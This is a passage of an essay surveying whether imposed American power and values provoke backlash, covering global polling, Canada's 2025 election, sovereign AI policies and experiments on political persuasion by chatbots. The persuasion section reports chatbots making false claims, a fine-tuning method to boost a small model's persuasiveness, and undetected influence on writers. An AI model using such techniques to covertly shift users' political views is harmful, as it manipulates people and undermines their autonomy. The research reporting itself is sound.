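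Some of these findings probably do apply to foreign powers. People in Lorraine reacted in much the same way to a foreign government and to their own, so the feeling does not seem to depend on who does the imposing. Punishing whole communities backfired when American forces did it by bombing in Vietnam. The evidence that rewards help comes entirely from states dealing with their own residents, but Rome's grants of citizenship suggest that a conqueror can use them too.

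The school studies apply least well to the way the United States usually deals with other countries. It seldom runs their schools or bans their languages. It more often applies pressure through loan conditions, trade threats or technology that people depend on, which parents cannot counter by sending their children to Sunday school.

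## Reactions to American pressure and American AI

People who resent an American tariff can tell a pollster that they dislike the United States, vote for a politician who defies it, or press their government to buy technology from other countries. Opinions are the easiest of these reactions to count but the hardest to interpret, because people can dislike a country without giving anything up, and their dislike may have little to do with the country's values.

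### Dislike of policy and dislike of values

Pew Research Center surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026. In the median country, 37% had a favourable view of the United States and 57% an unfavourable one (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*). Two years earlier, the median favourable share was 54% across 34 countries (Pew Research Center, 2024, *Views of the U.S.*). The list of countries changed in between, but that does not explain the drop, because the median also fell from 58% to 36% in 20 countries that Pew has polled every year since 2023 (Mo and Yang, 2026, *New poll finds China viewed more favorably than U.S.*, an article for a Chinese state news service).

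Most people objected to things President Trump had done. In the median country, 14% approved of his handling of Greenland, which he had demanded from Denmark, 18% approved of his tariffs, and 20% approved of his handling of Iran. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran three weeks after the interviews began, and Wike and colleagues found signs that views of the United States worsened in some countries as the war went on. In all 36 countries, people with confidence in Trump liked the United States more than people without it. Schulman (2026) reports in *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated* that this link was much weaker under President Biden and in Trump's first term.

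Opinions have also recovered quickly before. The share of Germans who said that the United States considered the interests of countries like theirs rose from 27% in 2007, under George W. Bush, to 54% in 2009, under Barack Obama. It fell to 19% in Trump's first term, rose to 51% in 2021 and stood at 23% in 2026. If Germans had been rejecting American values, their opinions would probably not have shifted with each change of president.

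One result looks more like a judgement on values. In the median country, only 39% of people said that the American government respects its own people's personal freedoms. In 2013, at least three quarters said so in each of a dozen countries, including Germany, Brazil and Japan. However, people who criticise the American government for violating freedoms may themselves value freedom highly.

American products kept their appeal during earlier slumps in opinion of the United States. *Taking the measure of America's powers of attraction* (RealClearWorld, 2017) reports that a median of 49% across 37 countries viewed the United States favourably in 2017, while about two thirds of people in those countries liked American films, music and television. They thought less of American ideas about democracy. *Why allies have mixed views of America* (WTOP, 2021) reports that a median of 72% across 16 advanced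 economies rated American technology above average or the best in 2021. These figures are too old to show whether the slump of 2026 has spread to American goods.

### Does interference make people hostile?

Wike and colleagues at Pew also asked people in 17 middle-income countries whether the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, which is close to asking about imposition. If hostility rose in proportion to perceived interference, countries where more people saw interference should have liked the United States less. The table shows eight of the 17 countries.

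| Country | Say the US interferes a great deal or a fair amount | Favourable view of the US |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 79% | 63% |
| Kenya | 77% | 63% |
| Pakistan | 76% | 15% |
| Colombia | 75% | 60% |
| Philippines | 75% | 56% |
| Turkey | 75% | 13% |
| Bangladesh | 56% | 26% |
| India | 47% | 45% |

Across all 17 countries, the correlation between the two columns is about 0.03, or practically no relationship. Filipinos and Turks were equally likely to say the United States interferes, yet Filipinos were four times as likely to view it favorably. This is weak evidence against the proportionality claim, because the question asks about interference in other countries in general, and people may welcome interference that hurts a rival. Even among Americans, 83% agree that their government interferes. In 2023, half the people Pew polled abroad said both that the United States interferes and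 that it contributes to peace and stability, according to Arab News' *Global survey reveals that US soft power remains strong*.

Views of the United States also changed unevenly over time. Mexico was the only country where they improved between 2025 and 2026, from 29% to 40% favourable, although just 11% of Mexicans approved of Trump's tariffs. In Nigeria, the favourable share among Muslims fell from 73% to 36% in one year, while 82% of Christians approved of the United States. Trump had accused Nigeria of letting Islamists kill Christians, and in December 2025 he ordered air strikes there. Nigerian Muslims and Christians disagreed about which group American policy favoured.

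### Politicians who compete to attack America

Local politicians influence how people see American policy. In *Elite Competition, Religiosity, and Anti-Americanism in the Islamic World*, Blaydes and Linzer (2012) used a 2007 Pew survey of 12,831 Muslims in 21 countries. Among those with an opinion, the share who disliked the United States ranged from 20% in Mali to 90% in Turkey. They wanted to explain this range, which is much wider than the usual year-to-year change within one country. By their account, even the anger over the 2003 invasion of Iraq had faded to pre-war levels by 2004.

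They propose that anti-Americanism spreads where Islamist and secular nationalist politicians compete for power. Both can credibly claim to oppose the United States, so as competition intensifies, each tries to appear more anti-American than the other. Ordinary people then hear more criticism of America and come to agree with it. Where nearly everyone is devout, the two sides compete less, and politicians have less reason to attack America.

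One study tested whether Muslims are more hostile to the United States in countries where modernisers and fundamentalists compete. It scored each person's hostility from 0 to 1 and measured competition by the share of Muslims in a country who saw a struggle between the two groups. An extra ten percentage points on that share was associated with about 0.05 more hostility, and the difference in hostility between the least and most divided countries was about 0.3. Devout people were 0.11 more hostile than other Muslims in the same country, but more devout countries tended to be less hostile overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Islam itself rejects American values.

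Blaydes and Linzer also checked whether contact with American power made people hostile. Imports from the United States made no clear difference, but they are a poor measure of imposition because people choose to buy them. The estimated effect of American aid was 0.17 for each billion dollars, with an uncertainty of 0.16, so the data are compatible with no effect or with a large one.

The main weakness is that nobody counted how often politicians attacked America. Respondents who disliked the United States may also have been quicker to see a struggle in their own country. *Contractual origins of anti-Americanism* (2024) adds that politicians would only use this tactic if they expected an audience for it, so a full theory has to explain why some publics respond and others don't. Still, the theory helps explain why the United States was popular in Bamako and loathed in Ankara, which a simple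 count of American actions cannot do.

### What happens when America takes a side

Corstange and Marinov (2012), in *Taking Sides in Other People's Elections*, ran a survey experiment in Lebanon after the 2009 parliamentary election, in which the United States had favoured one coalition and Iran the other. The experiment gave people different messages at random, so any average difference in their answers beyond chance came from the messages. When people heard a message in which an outside power backed particular candidates, supporters of those candidates wanted closer relations with that power, and their opponents wanted more distant ones. A message that only supported the democratic process had a moderating effect.

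Marinov's *Replication data for: Voter attitudes when democracy promotion turns partisan*, the record for a related article, covers a sample of 2,500 Lebanese voters. He argues there that educated and politically sophisticated voters are the most likely to reject partisan meddling because they understand the harm it does to democracy. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) found that Americans were more likely to condemn a foreign power and want retaliation when it helped the other party than when it helped their own.

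These results only partly fit the idea of backlash. Taking sides pushed opponents away but drew supporters closer, so the average attitude could change very little. The experiments also measured people's attitudes to the foreign power, which are different from their attitudes to democracy.

Sarah Bush and Amaney Jamal surveyed 1,650 Jordanian adults in November 2010 to test whether American support for women in politics changed people's views on the issue. They describe the results on Good Authority, a political science site. Everyone heard about Jordan's quota for women in parliament. One group also heard that an organisation funded by the American government supported women's participation, and another heard that some Jordanian imams did. Few respondents trusted the United States, but 66% of those who heard about the American support were willing to vote for a woman, compared with 64% of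 those who heard only about the quota. Hearing about the imams' support made no difference either, although most people trusted imams.

If the three groups were about the same size, the margin of error on that two-point gap is nearly six points either way. The experiment therefore rules out a large backlash but could have missed a small one. There was tentative evidence that both endorsements reduced support for female politicians more among women who opposed the monarchy than among women who supported it. Bush and Jamal suggest that people in an autocracy judge an endorsement partly by how they feel about the regime, which would explain why even the imams' support could put some women off.

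Public criticism may be riskier than support. Rochelle Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023) that governments often shame their rivals over human rights, even though criticism from a rival is the most likely to look like an attack and leaders are most likely to benefit from defying it. In earlier work, she and Erik Voeten examined the reviews in which United Nations members comment on each other's human rights records. They found that governments went easier on their friends, but that friends' recommendations were accepted more often than similar ones from other governments. This evidence is less secure than an experiment, since friends may make only the recommendations they expect to be accepted. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that American criticism can make people in China more satisfied with their own government's human rights record.

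### Living beside American troops

In *Outside the Wire* (2020), Michael Allen and colleagues surveyed people in 14 countries that host American forces. Those who had met American personnel, or gained economically from their presence, tended to think better of the troops, the American government and the American people. Bases should be a hard test of tolerance for American power, because foreign soldiers are the most visible sign of it.

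People who already like Americans are more likely to take a job on a base or drink in the same bars as soldiers. This may partly explain the result, and the survey cannot fully separate it from the effect of contact itself. The result still counts against the simplest version of the proportionality claim, that more exposure to a foreign power means more resentment. People can also accept a base and worry about it. In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs, an American research group, 61% of respondents thought the United States was responsible for keeping the world stable, while 47% saw American bases in their region as a threat to their independence (*Democracy's Promise*, 2022).

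### Canada's election of April 2025

Canada is the usual example of American pressure helping its targets. At the start of January 2025, the governing Liberals trailed the Conservatives by more than 20 points in the polls. Trump then imposed tariffs and kept saying that Canada should become the 51st state. On 28 April the Liberals won with 43.8% of the vote to the Conservatives' 41.3%, and Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre lost his own seat.

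Trump's threats very probably mattered, but nobody can say how much. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who was deeply unpopular, announced his resignation on 6 January. His successor, Mark Carney, a former central banker, cancelled the consumer carbon tax that Poilievre had built his campaign around opposing. These events and the threats fell within the same ten weeks and affected every province, so there is no unaffected group of Canadians to use as a comparison.

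The election results suggest a narrower reaction to Trump than a national uprising. The Conservatives gained almost eight points on the previous election. The Liberals won mainly because support for the left-wing New Democrats fell from 17.8% to 6.3%, as people who feared a Conservative government, or thought Carney could handle Trump, moved to the Liberals. Exposure to tariffs did not reliably produce Liberal votes, since the Conservatives won both seats in Windsor, a car-making city that depends on exports to the United States.

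Other behaviour is easier to connect to Trump. In April 2025, Canadians made about a third fewer return trips by car to the United States than a year earlier, and a change of prime minister would not explain that. Their anger has lasted. The share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14% to 44%, according to KIRO 7's *China and Xi are seen more favorably than the US and Trump*. In August 2026 Canada announced retaliatory tariffs on about $20 billion of American goods, as The Korea Times reported in *6 in 10 globally hold negative view of US* (2026). Canadians were defending their independence and jobs. Trump had not asked them to change their values, which most of them had long shared with Americans.

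American pressure does not always turn voters against the side it favors. In October 2025 the United States offered Argentina a $20 billion currency swap, and Trump said he would not be generous if President Javier Milei's side lost the coming legislative elections. Despite this open pressure on voters, Milei's party won clearly, with about 41% of the vote, weeks after a heavy defeat in Buenos Aires province. Voters may have feared a financial crisis more than they resented the threat. Lists of elections that Trump's opponents won, such as Canada's and Australia's in 2025, leave out cases like this one.

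### The American AI Exports Program

The United States is now trying to make its artificial intelligence the world's default. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order creating the American AI Exports Program. The order told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to assemble "full-stack" packages, which include everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models, security and applications. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. If officials approve a package, federal agencies can support it with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help.

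The order had political aims as well as commercial ones. It called for other countries to adopt American standards and ways of governing AI, and to depend less on technology from America's adversaries. This counts as value diffusion as defined here, at least where the standards concern speech, privacy or safety. But the order works through sales and subsidies, so it starts out much closer to emulation than to imposition.

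Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, presented the programme at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He rejected global governance of AI and told governments that real sovereignty meant owning and using the best technology available. He also offered to include partner countries' own AI companies in the American packages. His audience worried instead about what would happen if Washington one day refused to supply them.

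### Sovereign AI on American chips

Sovereign AI is AI that a state builds, hosts or governs itself to depend less on foreign suppliers. Few countries control everything they need for it. A locally owned data centre may run American cloud software, and a model trained from scratch on local texts usually still needs chips designed by Nvidia, an American company. In August 2025 Nvidia expected to earn more than $20 billion that financial year from sovereign AI projects.

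How easily a foreign government or company can cut off a country's AI depends on which part is foreign. An American company that hosts a model can close a customer's account within minutes. Chips installed in a country keep working, but their owner needs software updates and, after some years, replacements, which may require an American export licence. A model with freely downloadable weights is the hardest to take away, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

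Governments have reason to take seriously the risk of losing access to American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most countries, including India and Poland, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule before it took effect. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. That July the company cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored service within days, after Nayara had gone to court.

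The table shows some of the largest responses and what remains American in each.

| Project | Date and size | What remains American |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | March 2024; about $1.25 billion over five years | Most of the chips |
| Canada's sovereign computing strategy | 2024; C$2 billion, with C$926 million more in the November 2025 budget | Chips, and some of the data centres |
| EU's InvestAI | February 2025; €20 billion for very large computing centres, within a €200 billion target | Chips |
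| Stargate UAE | May 2025; a planned one-gigawatt data centre | Chips, OpenAI and Oracle as partners, and export licences |
| South Korea's computing plan | October 2025; more than 260,000 chips for government and industry | Chips, all from Nvidia |

India has pursued independence in AI and an American partnership together. At the February summit, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI released two large models it had trained in India on Nvidia chips, using government-subsidised computing. The same week, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Canada combined the two aims more awkwardly when it gave Cohere, a Toronto company, up to C$240 million to buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company.

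Europe has concentrated on cloud services. In October 2025 the European Commission opened a €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services and scored bidders partly on how exposed they were to foreign law. Four months earlier, a Microsoft executive had told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent. Some of Europe's alternatives still use American software. S3NS, controlled by the French defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud software in French data centres.

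### Can sovereignty make a country weaker?

Critics of these policies argue that countries are paying more for worse technology. India's five-year AI budget is under 2% of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. A ministry that has to use a weaker local model may serve its citizens less well, and a local company with a guaranteed customer has less reason to improve. American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market and European ones about 15%. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi judged it too late to build rivals to the largest American providers, though he still wanted Europe to keep control of its most sensitive data.

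The argument for local technology depends on how likely a cut-off is and how well that technology would protect against it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ministry pays $10 million a year for an American service, a local one would cost $13 million, and a cut-off would do $100 million of damage. If the local service prevented all of that damage, the extra $3 million would be worth paying whenever the yearly chance of a cut-off was above 3%. If the local service also relied on American chips and could prevent only half the damage, the chance would have to exceed 6%. Half-sovereign projects are therefore the hardest to defend, because they carry most of the extra cost but provide only some of the protection.

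Critics are right that almost no country could afford to copy every layer of American AI. They are less convincing when they object to cheap precautions, such as keeping copies of open models, storing sensitive records at home and avoiding contracts that are hard to leave. A government with a workable alternative can also negotiate a better price from an American supplier, even if it never switches.

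### A reaction to imposed values?

Sovereign AI policies began before the recent American pressure, which counts against reading them as a backlash. India approved its mission and Canada announced its C$2 billion in the spring of 2024, before Trump's re-election and more than a year before the AI Exports Program existed. American pressure since then has made these policies more urgent and brought them wider public attention.

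India's spending also suggests that it is more concerned about access and industry than about American values. It set aside about 44% of its AI budget for computing capacity and about 19% for the centre that develops Indian models. A country that mainly objected to American values would worry first about a model's answers to its citizens about religion, family or history, and could change those quite cheaply by adapting an open model. Chips don't change those answers, but they matter to a country that fears losing access or wants an industry of its own.

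India has also seen something closer to backlash. After Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50% in August 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi urged people to buy *swadeshi* products, reviving the word from the 1905 boycott. Senior ministers moved to email and office software from the Indian company Zoho. As in 1905, the grievance was more about power and trade than belief.

Values are more directly at stake in Europe's quarrel with Washington over online speech. American officials describe the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to deal with illegal content, as censorship of Americans. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The ban was an attempt to impose an American view of free speech through a penalty, and European leaders condemned it. However, they were defending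 an existing law, and they had wanted their own cloud companies for years before the dispute.

Some AI companies appeal to religion against foreign influence. In August 2025 the Malaysian company Zetrix AI launched NurAI, a model that it says follows Islamic law, and promoted it as an alternative to Western and Chinese systems. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain released an Arabic chatbot the same month and stressed its Islamic values. A company can advertise this way because it sees a market, so neither launch is good evidence of a religious revival. Large numbers of believers giving up a better American model for a religious one would be stronger evidence, particularly if they did so after a dispute over the American model's answers.

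So far, governments seem to pursue sovereign AI mostly as insurance and industrial policy, with resentment of American pressure adding to its popularity. This could change if American suppliers or officials made access depend on how a model answers moral or political questions. Governments could then identify and reject a specific value, and their citizens would encounter it every time they used the product.

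## Experiments on persuasion by AI

A government can build its own data centres while its citizens keep talking to American chatbots, sometimes about politics. If those conversations change beliefs, they could spread a dominant power's values without colonial governors, mission schools or trade threats. Researchers use large online experiments to study how conversations with AI systems, or text written by them, change people's beliefs. Chatbots in these experiments changed opinions and some small actions, but none of the main experiments has tested whether they can change a national or religious identity.

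### Which conditions could AI change?

Of the four conditions of resistance, grievance is the easiest to influence through conversation. A chatbot can argue that a foreign trade deal is fair, or give a resentful person evidence that it isn't. Shared identity would probably change more slowly, through what people read and write over years. Persuasion affects organisation when it gets people to sign petitions, give money or attend events.

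Persuasion by AI has less effect on opportunity, because a chatbot cannot disarm the police. But it could change people's beliefs about how many others would join a protest, and Kurzman's account of Iran suggests that those beliefs matter a great deal. Most experiments measure opinions about policy, which are closest to grievance, and a few measure actions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. Among people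 who had talked to GPT-4o and were surveyed again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and personal stories, were less persuasive than the one told only to be persuasive.

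Models that made more claims also made more false ones. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

In the British study, tailoring the argument to the listener added only about 0.4 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also saw no clear gain from interaction, but in the British study, which was much larger, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

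*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025) reports an experiment on immigration with 5,198 participants, in which a chatbot was about as persuasive as a video of a human advocate. A dominant power with a good film industry might therefore gain less from chatbots than comparisons with written messages suggest.

### Voters in three countries

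A person's choice of candidate is more closely tied to identity than their opinion on rail fares. Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' preferences in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

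According to one of the study's co-authors in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the second figure as 1.5 points. Opposition voters moved about 10 points in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. When the researchers stopped the chatbots from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

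About a third of the American effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten participants in Canada and Poland had changed their voting plans, as had about one in 25 in the United States (The Star, 2025, *Studies*). He added that voting intentions are not votes.

The American results suggest that firm loyalties are harder to change. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle observes that the chatbots made people warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing how they saw their own. Similarly, a person might come to think better of American ideas about free speech and remain just as attached to their own country and religion.

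The Canadian experiment took place in the last week of the April 2025 campaign, when Trump's threats had made many voters angry with the United States. Conversations with chatbots still moved people by about 10 points. But both main candidates rejected annexation, so the experiment did not test whether chatbots could persuade Canadians to side with the United States.

### Chatbots against professional persuaders

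Colonial governments relied on human persuaders such as missionaries, teachers and friendly chiefs. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with several kinds of human persuader. In three of its four experiments, British participants discussed one of ten policy proposals by text without knowing whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinions relative to the control group.

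| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week ahead; typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | Choice of issues; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
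| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 43 | Eight more hours, with a tool built on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group, by 4.1 points over the coached debaters and 8.2 over ordinary people. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and length. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

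In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their opinions a second time, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. It is unusual for a 15-minute conversation to have any effect months later, but 1.9 points is a small one. A hegemon that wanted to change minds permanently would have to repeat the conversations, and nobody knows whether their effects would add up.

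### From opinion to action

Boycotts and marches matter more to a ruler than opinions do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, in which chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Compared with a conversation about something else, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

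Across the 15 versions in the first experiment, how much a version changed opinions was practically unrelated to how much it increased signatures. In the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue had the largest effect on opinions and the smallest on signing. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

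In the fourth experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans*, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either conversation.

The petition results matter more for resistance than the debating contest does. They suggest that AI is good at getting sympathisers to take part, which is what organisers do. This would help whichever side has more supporters who have not yet acted. In a country where many people resent a foreign power but do nothing about it, that side is likely to be the nationalists. However, signing a petition takes only a minute, so the results may not apply to riskier acts such as joining a strike, which can get someone fired.

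### Help with writing

People also use AI to help with their own writing, where nobody is obviously trying to persuade them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The posts from this group leaned towards that answer, and so did the group's opinions in a survey afterwards.

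*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a smaller experiment that is closer to the subject of foreign influence. Agarwal and colleagues studied 118 people and found that AI suggestions moved Indian writers towards Western styles. This fits neither imposition nor emulation well. Nobody made the writers accept the suggestions, but accepting one to finish a sentence quickly is hardly a decision to copy the West.

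*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests an explanation for how such assistants influence people. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but if the explanation is right, a writer could end up with different opinions without ever feeling overruled.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how a writer's use of AI changes how readers perceive the writer's opinions. If millions of people wrote with the same few assistants, they might misjudge what their neighbours believed. That could delay a protest movement whose members each think they are alone, or encourage one with less support than it appears to have.

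Language belongs to what Chatterjee called the inner domain, which nationalists defend most fiercely. A gradual change in how Indians write might therefore go unnoticed for years, then cause great offence once someone pointed it out.

### Why AI might weaken backlash

The first reason to think AI would weaken resistance is that it makes persuasion cheaper. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could talk to only one person at a time. A chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once, in many languages, at any hour. Colonial rulers, by contrast, had to depend on interpreters and chiefs who had interests of their own.

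The Polish results show that AI persuasion can work outside English-speaking countries, but none of these experiments took place in a former colony or in a language with little written material. The fear that AI will exploit each person's particular weaknesses has little support so far, because personalisation made AI only slightly more persuasive.

People feel reactance when they think a freedom is threatened, and a chatbot that politely answers questions doesn't create that threat because a conversation does not look like an order. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents who are strongly attached to their trait (V = 0.9) put more effort into teaching it when the share of people outside the home who have it falls from 20% to 10%, and their child becomes more likely to keep it.

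Suppose instead that a foreign chatbot cuts the child's contact with such people by the same amount, but the parents do not notice. They make no extra effort, so their own teaching still succeeds with probability 0.72, and the chance that the child keeps the trait falls from 0.776 to

0.72 + (0.28 × 0.1) = 0.748.

The same influence strengthens the identity when parents see it and weakens it when they don't. Chatbots would be better than school bans at avoiding backlash only as long as families did not see them as a threat.

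### What happens when people know the source?

Labels that reveal a message's source have mostly had weak effects on how persuasive it is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made them about one point less persuasive than the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

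An earlier review, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes studies that did find a penalty for labeling arguments as AI-written. In one, people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried such a label. The results may differ because people can be persuaded by an argument they rate as unpersuasive. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so their result may not apply to subjects that people care about deeply.

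*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment in which 403 American adults debated a chatbot that argued against their opinion. The chatbot was always GPT-4o, but it was introduced to some people as the American "DiscoveryAI" and to others as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the conversation, people doubted the Chinese model's good intentions more, but rated its competence about the same. After it, they had changed their minds by similar amounts whichever label they saw, and they had not argued back more against the Chinese one.

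This is striking, given how much many Americans distrust China, but the experiment tested a fairly harmless foreign source. The introduction described a new product from a Chinese company, not an attempt by Beijing to change Americans' minds. One of the two topics was whether social media makes people stupid. The participants were also citizens of the dominant power, who have less reason than Iranians or Kenyans to connect a foreign voice with a history of foreign control.

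In the experiment, Liu and colleagues measured collective narcissism, a defensive belief in the greatness of one's own nation. People who had more of it changed their minds less, whether they thought the chatbot was American or Chinese. Strong nationalists may be harder to persuade in general, in which case their resistance to a foreign chatbot would not prove that its nationality had provoked them.

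Warning people that the AI was biased towards the opposing party had a clearer effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most economists reject, for example that "Buy American" rules make the country richer. Before ChatGPT argued against this belief, some participants read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

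On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw this one, so the warning reduced the effect by 28%. People who read it wrote more, argued more and were less willing to use AI for this purpose again. A general statement that AI models can be biased had a smaller effect, so people seem to have reacted to the idea that the AI belonged to their opponents.

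This experiment comes closest to what a nationalist politician or a cleric could do. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants read only one short message, however, whereas a politician or cleric could tell followers every week that a chatbot works for the Americans. Even the stronger warning left nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect in place. Because it reduced persuasion without reversing it, the result does not count as backlash.

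### Refusal and rival chatbots

A campaign could also fail because people ignore it. Nearly all participants in these experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot, and Rand told Waldron that getting people to engage at all is hard. A warning that makes people less willing to use an AI could therefore matter more than one that makes them argue with it. People can stop using an AI, whereas the German-American parents who distrusted Ohio's schools still had to send their children somewhere.

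Hackenburg and colleagues showed in *Science* that a movement could cheaply make its own persuasive AI. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available model small enough to run on a laptop, and trained a second model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least a dozen candidates. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They warn that groups promoting radical political or religious ideas could use the same method.

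Local religious leaders would have an advantage over a foreign power because their audience already knows and trusts them. The human persuaders who lost to AI were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that AI's lead may not extend to people the audience trusts. A village imam who used a chatbot to draft his sermons would have both his congregation's trust and the chatbot's facts. In nineteenth-century Punjab, the Arya Samaj learned from the missionaries it opposed, and competition between them left people more aware of their religion. Competing chatbots could have the same effect, even if each was persuasive on its own.

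Exposure of a hidden campaign could also do more damage than any label. The soldiers who rebelled in 1857 believed in a secret plan to convert them, though none existed. If a newspaper proved that a foreign government had been paying for slanted answers about religion, nationalists would have evidence for such a rumour. No experiment has measured the effect of such a scandal, because the effect would depend on people discussing it with one another.

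### Coppock and the missing backlash

Outside AI research, political scientists have searched extensively for people whose beliefs grow stronger when they see evidence against them. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that American conservatives who read a correction about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that Iraq had possessed them. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and could not reproduce the effect.

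In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock concludes from a series of randomised experiments that when people receive information about a policy, those who like it and those who dislike it both move a little towards the information, by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. In earlier work with Andrew Guess, he looked for backlash on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found none.

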